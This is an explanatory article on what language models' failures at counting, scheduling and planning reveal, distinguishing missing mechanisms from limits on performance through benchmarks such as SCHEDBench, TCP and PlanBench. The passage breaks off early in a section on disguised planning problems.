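# What language models' failures on simple tasks reveal: missing mechanisms or limits on performance

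## What a failed task can and cannot show

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their abilities are uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

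Models of the same year lose count of short rows of symbols. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the median model lost count at 50 items. Models also struggle to make timetables. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave thirteen models various scheduling problems, and GPT-5.5, the best overall, produced a valid university timetable for only one of 21 problems.

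Researchers disagree about what failures on simple tasks reveal. A February 2026 survey co-written by Peiyang Song of Caltech, described in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, attributes many of these failures to the design of the networks and expresses doubt that larger models and more data will remove them all. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against inferring too quickly from a failure that a model lacks an ability, because it can fail for reasons that have little to do with that ability. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer.

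### How a model produces an answer

Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are often parts of words, so the model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a fixed series of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one token.

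In this loop, every forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the question is, so a model that must answer at once has only a fixed number of successive steps to work the answer out. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for every later token, even if it is wrong.

Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It lets the model get around the fixed number of steps in a forward pass. A model that multiplies two long numbers, for example, can write down the partial products and read them back in later forward passes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showing that transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass, and that each further token extends what they can compute. In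 the early 2020s users got this effect by asking a model to think step by step. Developers now build it in by training reasoning models, which are language models with extra training in writing long visible reasoning. These models typically learn from worked examples, and then from rewards for correct answers in fields where a program can check them.

Different mechanisms, meaning different internal computations, can produce the same next-token prediction. A network could predict the token after "17 + 25 =" because it has stored that sum or because it adds. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that visible reasoning is "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought", which describes the output accurately but doesn't identify the mechanism. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) treats the long dispute over whether models are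 look-up tables as a question about which algorithm the network runs, and argues that at least some behaviour depends on internal representations that a table of stored responses cannot account for.

### Competence and performance

The terms for distinguishing an ability from its display come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. He attributed the false starts and broken rules in real speech to memory limits, distraction and error, and held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker unaffected by them.

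Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Similarly, infants who drop their toys still expect unsupported objects to fall, but they have no good way to show it in natural settings. When psychologists had infants watch a puppet show, which requires no control of the hands, the infants stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

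Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without saying what a model "knows", which avoids an argument about whether it can know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success for a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats on an exam can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models routinely suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but seldom suspect that a model with a bad score has it. The linguist Roni Katzir denies that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all.

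If "ideal conditions" can exclude any obstacle, no failure will ever count against any system. Millière and Rathkopf therefore propose asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts and operations that explain the system's success when things go well. If it lies elsewhere, it is an auxiliary factor, a cause of failure outside the ability itself.

Whether a failure counts against an ability depends on which ability is being tested, as a dispute about analogies shows. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could complete letter-string analogies as well as people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and concluded that they lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. Counting is an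 outside demand in a test of analogy, so failing because of it doesn't show that a model can't draw analogies. In a test of counting, the same weakness would be evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### Causes of failure outside the ability

Millière and Rathkopf sort auxiliary factors for language models into three kinds, of which task demands are the most familiar. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether models track agreement between subject and verb. One method showed the model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked for the number of the better one. The other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, and it often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when its probabilities follow the grammar closely.

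A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can run part of its network repeatedly before it produces a token. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. After a few repetitions it gave "jars" the higher probability, but after more repetitions it gave the higher probability to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The question and the trained network stayed the same throughout. With ordinary models, testers can vary the amount of computation by changing how many tokens of visible reasoning they allow.

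The remaining kind is interference between mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. During training, the network developed a circuit that could compute such sums in general. It still failed on new sums because it had also memorised answers to the sums it was trained on, and these interfered with the output. Its scores on new sums improved only after further training had removed the memorised answers. This is the clearest of the three examples because the researchers could see both mechanisms, but it comes from a tiny network trained on a single task. It shows that interference can mask an ability, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

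Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model hasn't really solved a problem if it solved it in an unhuman way. If a network adds numbers by a method that no child learns at school, and the method works for numbers that were not in its training data, the network can add. A table of stored sums cannot add, however human its answers look, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table. On this view, competence depends on how far a method generalises, not on how closely it resembles human thinking.

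### Absent, limited or untried

A wrong answer alone has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack any procedure for the task and rely on patterns that happened to work on similar problems. It may have a procedure that is noisy or lacks the capacity for problems above a certain size. It may also have a usable procedure but not start it.

*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a set of geometry tasks, has examples of the last two. It used a second model to read failed attempts, along with any visible reasoning, and label the type of failure. In one case, a model that had to compute a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way to join scattered points into triangles, described the problem as computationally infeasible and returned an empty list. In a case from another task, the model's sequence of labels matched the correct one everywhere except at one borderline corner. The near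 miss suggests that the model had a working method but made a slip. The empty list shows less, because a model might give up on a task it could have done or on one for which it had no method. To find out which, researchers have to get the model to try, by prompting or further training, which they call elicitation.

The expected result of changing the test differs for each explanation. Extra computation and a friendlier format should help if the model has a limited procedure, but do little if it has none. A model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse when the experimenter changes the names or wording but not the problem itself. A noisy procedure should produce scattered errors, so repeated attempts should disagree and a majority vote among them should improve the result. These expectations are rough, and mixtures are common. For example, a network can have a general method for small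 cases and guess on large ones.

A limit on performance also has a mechanism, so "mechanism" and "limit" are not rival explanations. In Yetman's example, two people have the same accurate street map, and the one who lines it up backwards reliably gets lost while the other reliably reaches the destination. The first person fails because of how they use the map, not because of the map itself. Something similar seems to happen inside language models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity, recovered the length of a word list at least 85% of the time at every length but one. The model's own answers were right only 0% to 25% of the time at several odd lengths. This can be described either as a missing mechanism for counting or as a limit on delivering a count the model already has, and the open question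 is why the information fails to reach the answer. A successful readout also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, since, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, researchers can decode features from a network that contribute little to what it does.

### How far a failure should move belief

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out the usual argument from failure in *Deflating Deflationism*. A model with a certain capability should do well on any task for which that capability is enough, so if it fails at such a task, we should be less confident that it has the capability. They class this as inference to the best explanation, which works only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capability in place. They think there is such an explanation when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model receives the word as three tokens and has no direct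 access to the letters, so its error resembles poor eyesight more than poor arithmetic.

Some invented numbers show how much the rival explanations matter. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. A model without the ability fails the test with probability 0.95, since it may guess right now and then. A model with the ability would still fail with probability 0.6, because the format is awkward and the token allowance short. The model fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it lacks the ability is now

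0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61.

The observer has moved from 50% to 61%, which is hardly a finding. Now suppose the experimenters repair the format, show the model a few worked examples and raise the allowance, so that a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time. If the model fails this version, the same calculation gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95.

The incapable model is no more likely to fail than before. All of the gain comes from closing off the other ways to fail.

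The conclusion also depends on how confident the observer was before the test. Someone who was 90% confident that the model has the ability, perhaps because it had just proved a hard theorem, would put the probability that the ability is missing at 15% after the careless test and 68% after the careful one. This is one reason two competent people can read the same result and still disagree.

Repetition is a poor substitute for controls. Ten failures on the careless test, if they were independent, would take the even-handed observer from 50% to 99%. But if the awkward format is what defeats a capable model, it will defeat it all ten times, and the ten failures together carry no more information than one. A success on the careless test would have been worth more than a failure: with these numbers it raises the probability that the ability is present to 89%. (That assumes the model could not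 have memorised the answers, which is the worry behind the whole literature on contaminated tests.)

Firestone describes two cases in which failure persisted despite the controls. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be to blame. So researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made the case for a missing competence much stronger. In the other case, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple puzzles about shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. This failure is hard to blame on the pictures or the form of the answer, because the puzzles the networks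 learned easily came from the same set and also required a choice between two categories.

### When every part must be right

Many tests require every part of an answer to be correct, which makes failure likely even for a system that handles almost every part correctly. Sharma and Sharma, for example, score a schedule on whether it is feasible, meaning that it breaks none of its hard constraints, the rules it has to obey. A single clash between two lectures makes a whole timetable infeasible. If a model gets each of a task's n parts right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability p^n.

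The problems in *SCHEDBench* average about 30 constraints in one family of nurse rosters, 157 in university timetables and 740 in the largest family of project schedules. The formula gives the following chances of a flawless result for problems of those sizes.

| Number of parts (n) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 157 | 21% | 85% | 98% |
| 740 | 0.06% | 48% | 93% |

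The formula also implies that a large difference in score can come from a small difference in reliability. On a task with 157 parts, a model that gets each part right 98.1% of the time will produce a flawless result about one time in twenty. At 99.6%, it will do so about half the time. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is enough to produce scores of 5% and 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the second model has grasped something the first has missed.

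The formula is a baseline from which real tasks depart. Errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads one rule may break it forty times and follow all the others, so it produces flawless results more often than its average accuracy per part would suggest. Parts also differ in difficulty, and in some tasks an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The formula also doesn't show why p has the value it does. One would expect a score of zero on a long task whether a model had a sound procedure with a 2% error rate or no procedure at all. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the individual errors or at shorter versions of the task.

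It helps to score wrong answers separately from missing ones. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), which uses some of the same scheduling problems, classifies every run as feasible, infeasible, no solution or failed run. Timeouts and unreadable output fall under the last two. A single failure rate would have combined these with schedules that a model completed but got wrong.

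Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply the all-or-nothing standard to competence. By their definition, a model has a competence only if it answers correctly across a whole family of problems, at every size and in every equivalent wording. In the family they test, the model reads a shuffled list of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version rewords some of the facts, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of the pairs.

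This condition is demanding, and as a definition of competence it drops most of what Chomsky meant by the word. A person given 1,024 shuffled facts and no pencil would also fail to meet it, and nobody would conclude that the person doesn't understand "behind". Jiang and Zhai say that a violation does not identify its internal cause. Their method is more useful for finding patterns in the failures. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, was right more than 99% of the time on both versions in lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one, and it had not run out of room to write. Random slips would have lowered both scores about equally, so the 29-point gap suggests that something went wrong in how the model handled the reworded facts, though the scores alone are not enough to identify what.

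## Making a schedule

An invalid schedule does not reveal what went wrong, just as a wrong answer in Jiang and Zhai's test does not. In a small staff rota, for example, many different faults can produce an invalid schedule.

Ana, Ben and Cleo run a clinic from Monday to Thursday. Each day has an early and a late shift, and each shift needs exactly one person. Nobody may work twice in one day, work an early shift on the day after a late one, or work more than three shifts in total. Ben is away on Tuesday and can't work late on Thursday. Suppose a model returns this rota:

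| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Late | Cleo | Cleo | Ben | Cleo |

It breaks one rule, because Ben works late on Wednesday and early on Thursday. Swapping the two names on Wednesday would make it valid.

The model may have misread the rule about rest as forbidding a late and an early shift on the same day, in which case the rota is valid. Or it may have understood every rule and searched badly. Someone who fills in the days in order and gives Ana the early shift each time has used up her three shifts by Thursday. Ben and Cleo then have to cover Thursday, and since Ben can't work late, he has to work early. Fixing this requires changing a previous day, and a model that never goes back ends up with exactly this rota. The model could also have lost track of who worked late on Wednesday by the time it reached Thursday, which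 would have the same result. Or it may have worked out the valid rota and then written Wednesday's names in the wrong rows.

Each explanation suggests a different follow-up. If the model misread the rule, it should approve Ben's two shifts when asked about them directly. Raising the limit to four shifts per person removes the dead end on Thursday, so a model that searches badly should do better. A running list of who worked late and how many shifts each person has left should help with bookkeeping, and a format that spells out "Wednesday, late: Ana" should keep the model from putting names in the wrong row. In a more drastic test, the model only translates the rules into a formal notation and leaves the search to a solver, a program that finds solutions satisfying a set of constraints. If the rota is still wrong, the model mistranslated the rules.

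In most scheduling tests, the model has to produce the finished schedule in one step. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* points out that this makes it hard to tell whether the model misread a constraint or failed in its search for a schedule.

### Thirteen models without tools

*SCHEDBench*, a benchmark by Sharma and Sharma, contains 1,132 problems from established collections in operations research, the study of how to allocate limited resources. Some are job-shop problems, in which each job is a fixed sequence of steps on particular machines and each machine handles one step at a time. Others are project-scheduling problems, in which activities depend on one another and share limited resources. In the single-mode form, each activity has one duration and one set of resource needs. In the multi-mode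 form, the scheduler also chooses among several ways of doing each activity, some of which use supplies that are not replenished. The rest are nurse rosters and university timetables.

Sharma and Sharma used templates to turn each problem into English. Two annotators compared 100 of the texts with the originals and found no errors in meaning. Each model received one problem at a time with its rules, and had to reply with only the schedule, without tools, code or explanation. A program then checked the schedule against every hard constraint. The newest of the thirteen models, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026.

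| Family | Problems | Mean number of constraints | Feasible, GPT-5.5 | Feasible, average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 262 | 696 | 98.1% | 14.5% |
| Projects, single-mode | 400 | 322 | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Projects, multi-mode | 300 | 740 | 56.7% | 17.5% |
| University timetables | 21 | 157 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Nurse rosters from a competition | 69 | 107 | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Nurse rosters from a research library | 80 | 30 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
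| All | 1,132 | | 55.9% | 15.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and no other model exceeded 25%. Unreadable output explains almost none of these low scores, since the checking program failed to extract a schedule from only 56 of 14,716 replies. However, the program could not have detected when a model put the right name in the wrong row.

The number of constraints in a problem family is a poor guide to what solving it requires. Producing a valid job-shop schedule requires no search, because a scheduler can finish one job before starting the next, so that no two steps ever compete for a machine. This method is slow. In one *SCHEDBench* problem, ten film scenes pass through five crew stations, and the best known schedule takes 590 hours, while handling one scene at a time would take 2,507. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 ever uses a method like this, because Sharma and Sharma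 report the quality of its valid schedules only for all families together. Seven models produced no valid job-shop schedules, even though they could have used this method. The method still requires bookkeeping, since a model must add up a long series of durations correctly.

The same reasoning makes GPT-5.5's weak result on single-mode projects more surprising. It got 57% of the projects with about 30 activities right, 23% of those with about 60, and 4% of those with 90 or 120. The mathematical difficulty of finding a valid schedule can't explain these failures, because doing one activity at a time, in any order that respects the dependencies, breaks none of the limits on shared resources. But the problem also asks for the shortest possible schedule, so GPT-5.5 presumably made mistakes when it tried to run activities at the same time. Asking for any valid schedule, however long, would show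 how many of the failures disappear without that requirement.

Multi-mode projects do require a search, because a careless choice of modes can exhaust the budget. GPT-5.5 found a valid schedule for 31% of multi-mode projects with about 30 activities, compared with 57% of single-mode projects of the same size.

The competition rosters barely distinguish the models. With the plainest wording, nine of the thirteen models solved exactly 45 of the 69 rosters. With the full range of wordings, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best, yet it solved no job-shop problems. A model's average over all six families hides such differences, so it is a poor guide to which part of scheduling the model does badly.

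### Constraints and mistakes

If each constraint counts as one part of the task, the formula p^n gives a rough idea of how reliable a model has to be. With 322 constraints, the average for single-mode projects, a model that satisfies each one 98% of the time would produce a valid schedule in 0.15% of cases. At 99.9%, it would do so in 72% of cases. By the same formula, GPT-5.5's 22% corresponds to about 99.5% reliability per constraint, and the average model's 3.5% to about 99.0%.

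These figures assume that the constraints are equally hard and independent, but comparing problem families contradicts both assumptions. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 would be 99.997% reliable per constraint on job-shop problems but 98.1% on timetables. On a job-shop problem with 696 constraints, a model follows a rule such as "start a step once the previous step has finished and the machine is free", and applying that rule correctly satisfies all the constraints at once.

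One mistake can also cause several violations. In an example from *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025), the checking program found eight violations in the model's schedule for eight tasks, and these came from about three mistakes. Four violations were for overbooking one resource, which happened only because the model had assigned that resource to Task 6, which didn't need it. Three more arose because the model scheduled Task 7 to overlap with three tasks that had to be kept apart from it. The last was an overlap between Task 6 and Task 1. The model also gave the total length as 23 time units, although the last task in its own schedule ended at 27. Starting Task 6 two units later, moving Tasks 4 and 8 back by one unit and leaving Task 7 until the end would have produced a valid schedule.

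The invented resource looks like the result of a misreading or a mistake in keeping track, and the overlaps could equally come from a failed search for a short schedule. One output can contain several of the faults that appeared separately in the rota example.

Jain and Wetter also tested which kinds of constraint cause trouble. They began with projects whose only rules were that one task must finish before another starts, and added these rules one at a time, up to 200. They then added periods when a resource is unavailable, deadlines and earliest start times, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. They scored each model by its share of valid schedules, giving more weight to problems with more constraints. When they added the other rules to the most layered of these projects, Grok 4's score fell from 0.98 to 0.18 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.90 to 0.29. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.96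 to 0.92, and o3's rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.93.

They conclude that the interaction of different constraints is the main bottleneck. That is plausible for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the change hardly affected two of the nine models. The harder problems also differ in more than the interaction. They contain more constraints and require search, whereas a simple procedure can find a valid order when the only constraints are about order.

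When the task became moving racks of servers between data centres, o3 dropped to 0.21 while Grok 4 rose to 0.48. The new wording alone may not explain these changes, because the data-centre problems also had different resources and sequences of tasks.

In o3's invalid schedules, 94% of the errors concerned the order of tasks, while for Grok 4 the largest share, 48%, were forbidden overlaps. These shares are hard to interpret because they aren't adjusted for how many rules of each kind a problem contained. In the eight-task example, ten rules set the order of two tasks and 21 forbade an overlap. Six of the 21 covered pairs whose order was already fixed, so a model that got the order right satisfied both rules. A tally of errors can show a researcher which part of the schedule to examine, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model may have put a task in the wrong order because it missed the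 rule, forgot it or couldn't find a place that satisfied it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling in Heterogeneous HPC* (2025) describes a similar pattern when models schedule work on a computer cluster. Every model assigned every task to a suitable machine, but only about half the models strictly followed the constraints. Most models struggled with precise timing, data-transfer arithmetic and dependencies between tasks.

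### Room to reason

GPT-5.4 finished last in *SCHEDBench*, with 3.7%, while GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, finished first. The test settings make it unsafe to conclude from this gap that the newer model has acquired a way of scheduling that the older one lacked.

Sharma and Sharma ran the models with default settings and don't list how much reasoning each one did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.4 mini* pages give "none" as the default reasoning effort, and its *GPT-5.5* page gives "medium". According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal thinking, while Google lists "high" as the former default of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The two models at the top of the ranking therefore reason by default, while the three at the bottom, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4, reason minimally or not at all.

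The instructions made things worse for these three. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises developers who switch reasoning off to encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. *SCHEDBench* required the reply to begin with the first line of the schedule and to contain no reasoning. If GPT-5.4 ran with its default setting, it had to choose the first start time before writing anything down and could not revise it. Its 3.7% result is a fair measure of how well it schedules under those conditions, but weak evidence about whether it has a usable procedure for scheduling.

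*TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 600 small scheduling problems. In each one, two colleagues discuss a project with three tasks and mention their working hours, breaks and time zones. The model has to give the earliest time or date by which they can finish. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, it was right 10% of the time, about as often as random guessing. Its score rose to 58% when the prompt asked it to write out its reasoning first. The model and the problems were the same, so most of its failures when answering directly came from having no space to work through the problem.

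Room to write out the steps didn't help every model. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, went from 6.2% to 6.4%, still below the 9.2% expected from guessing. The problems have only three tasks, so a long accumulation of small errors is an unlikely explanation for its low score. Gemma 3 27B may lack a procedure that GPT-4.1 has, or may have one so unreliable that writing out the steps doesn't help.

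Across the models, wrong answers tended to come with shorter outputs. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign of insufficient reasoning. The GPT-4.1 result fits that explanation, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it, because a model that misses a constraint will also have less to write about.

### The same problem in other words

If a model fails at search, rewording the problem should make little difference, because the valid schedules stay the same. Sharma and Sharma tested this with 470 problems, each written in several versions. A plain version kept the original names and order. In others, they shuffled the constraints, changed the names and setting (from a factory to a film studio, for example), or rephrased the sentences, and in a final version they did all three. Researchers in formal planning have used a similar approach, replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones.

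The full set of changes lowered the average share of valid schedules from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5 fell much further, from 84.0% to 61.5%, and nearly all of the drop was in project scheduling. It fell from 82% to 20% on single-mode projects and from 89% to 53% on multi-mode projects, but stayed at 98% on job-shop problems.

This is among the most informative results in the benchmark. The model produced valid schedules for 82 of 100 projects, so it evidently had a procedure that worked for most of them, and changing the words did not change the mathematics. The cause of the drop must therefore lie in how the model read the text or in how the wording affected its later work. Occasionally misreading a dependency would be enough, since by the p^n formula reliability per constraint would only have to fall from 99.94% to 99.50%.

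Sharma and Sharma looked at each change separately to find out which mattered. They compared violation rates, the number of broken constraints per assignment in the schedule, because many models produced almost no valid schedules even for the plain version. Since any rewording might shift this rate a little by chance, they also made three random versions of 150 problems for each kind of change and measured how much the rate varied between them. They counted a change as beyond noise only if the rates for the plain and altered versions differed by clearly more than that.

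Shuffling the constraints passed this test for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. In Llama 3.3, the median shift was 0.091, compared with 0.048 between two shuffled versions. Rephrasing passed only for Llama 4 Maverick, and changing the names and settings didn't pass for any model.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this control. The models ran at temperature zero, so they always picked the most probable token, and the random versions differed in their wording. Much of the variation between them was therefore also a response to wording. If a change of setting stays within the noise, moving from the plain text to a film studio affects a model no more than moving from a film studio to a factory. The setting may still have an effect, as Sharma and Sharma acknowledge.

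The analysis also doesn't explain GPT-5.5's collapse, which could have come from one of the three changes or from their combination. The model's median shift was zero for each individual change because more than half of its schedules had no violations before or after, and the median doesn't show what happened to the rest.

One would expect a model that starts placing tasks before taking in all the constraints to be sensitive to order. The sensitivity could come from poor reading, if the model gives too little weight to rules in some positions. It could equally come from a search that starts with whatever comes first, like that of the person who filled in the clinic's rota day by day. Two of the five affected models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, do little or no reasoning by default, which leaves them few other ways to proceed.

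Ding and colleagues looked more closely at how wording interferes by building each dialogue from a plain list of the same facts and testing three reasoning models on both. Scores were lower on the dialogues, falling from 87.2% to 81.4% for o4-mini, from 67.5% to 62.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 73.3% to 71.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one dialogue, coworkers talk on September 7 about a project that starts on Saturday, September 11. The model started on the 11th and reached the right answer when given the plain list, but when given the dialogue it started on the 7th and calculated a finish date before the project was due to begin.

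A model could make such errors because it doesn't know which weekday a date falls on or how far apart two time zones are. Ding and colleagues tested this by adding those facts to the prompt. Scores didn't improve, and o4-mini's fell to 69.3%, so not knowing these facts isn't the main problem.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason less about the dialogues, using an average of 5,993 tokens, compared with 7,395 for the plain lists. In one case it solved the plain version by splitting the three tasks between both people, but in the dialogue it gave all three to one person, which delayed the finish. It had the constraints available but settled too early for a poor plan. Wording can apparently hurt performance either by hiding a constraint or by making a model stop searching sooner, and comparing final scores would not distinguish the two.

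All of these texts are tidier than real requests. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge that their templates produce unusually regular language, and Ding and colleagues used a language model to write the dialogues. Natural-language scheduling tests date back at least to *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), in which Huaixiu Steven Zheng and colleagues asked models to plan trips, meetings and calendars. *NL Schedule* (2026), by Liao and colleagues, has fuller descriptions based on real-world materials from four domains.

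### Handing the search to a solver

Sharma and Sharma also ran a version of the most drastic test from the rota example. They gave nine of the models the 470 problems with all the changes of wording and let them write a program for a solver instead of a schedule. GPT-5.4's share of valid schedules rose from 8.5% to 39.6%, and from 0% to 100% on job-shop problems.

GPT-5.4 turned every job-shop problem in the sample into a correct program, so it understood the constraints, however the problems were worded. It must therefore have scored zero on the direct version because it failed at the search or bookkeeping needed to build the schedule.

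GPT-5.4, however, solved none of the nurse rosters from the research library, either directly or with a solver, although each has only about 30 constraints. Since the solver does the searching, the model probably failed to read the rules correctly or to express them in code. The same problem seems to explain most of its remaining failures on single-mode projects, where the solver raised its score only from 0% to 13%.

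Writing solver code is itself a skill, though, and can become another auxiliary factor. Llama 3.3 scored 10.2% without code and 0.6% with it. A program may run without errors but return a schedule that satisfies the wrong constraints.

The follow-up, *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, reduces this difficulty with a language that has only seven kinds of statement. For example, to say that task A must finish before task B starts, a model writes "before" followed by the names of the two tasks. A fixed program then converts the statements into a form the solver can use, so the model no longer has to declare variables or decide how to encode a shared resource.

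On 300 problems, every smaller model tested with this language produced more valid schedules. The best went from 23.7% when it wrote schedules directly to 55.3%, and the second best from 1.3% to 28.3%. With ordinary solver code, the best model had reached only 21.7%, slightly less than with no solver. Switching from that code to the small language cut its failures by about 43%, so much of what could have looked like misunderstanding of the problems was trouble with the code.

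The best model still failed on 45% of the problems, even though it no longer had to do the search and had very little code to write. It still had to translate the text into statements. A model can get this wrong because it misunderstands a constraint, or because it drops a line or miscopies a number in a long list. Giving it the constraints one at a time would help distinguish these causes, since misunderstandings should persist while copying errors should mostly disappear.

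## Planning problems with the meaningful names removed

The timetable tests swapped one set of meaningful words for another, such as a factory for a film studio. Researchers in formal planning go further and use misleading or meaningless words, so a model has only the stated rules to work from. From 2022 to 2024, a group led from Arizona State University used this method to argue that language models don't plan at all.

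### One problem under two sets of names

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems of this kind. One of its domains, or sets of rules, is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take a block or stack anything on it if another block is already on top.

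Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The tower has to be built from the bottom, because putting A on B right after taking C off A achieves half the goal but leaves B under A, where it can't be moved onto C. The following plan builds the tower in the right order, and then appears again with every name replaced by a random string.

| Step | Original names | Random strings |
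|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | mef j2 q4 |
| 2 | put down C | wob j2 |
| 3 | pick up B | kzt x9 |
| 4 | stack B on C | rud x9 j2 |
| 5 | pick up A | kzt q4 |
| 6 | stack A on B | rud q4 x9 |

Under the original names, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. In the disguised version, "kzt" applies to an object only if "lum" and "pov" are true of the object and "dref" is true. The other rules are renamed in the same way. Swapping the names turns any valid plan for one version into a valid plan for the other, so the shortest plan still has six steps.

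Conventional planning programs treat names as labels, so disguising the names makes no difference to them. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains.

*PlanBench* includes a version that replaces the meaningful names with random strings and another, Mystery Blocksworld, that replaces them with misleading real words. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

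### The case for retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares testing a model to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first time interviewers ask, they learn something about how a candidate thinks, but later they mostly learn who has prepared. A model trained on much of the web may have read so much about stacking blocks that it can piece together a plausible plan from memory, which Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Changing the names in the problem should make remembered plans harder to find without making the planning harder, so on this argument, a model whose score collapses after the change was relying on retrieval.

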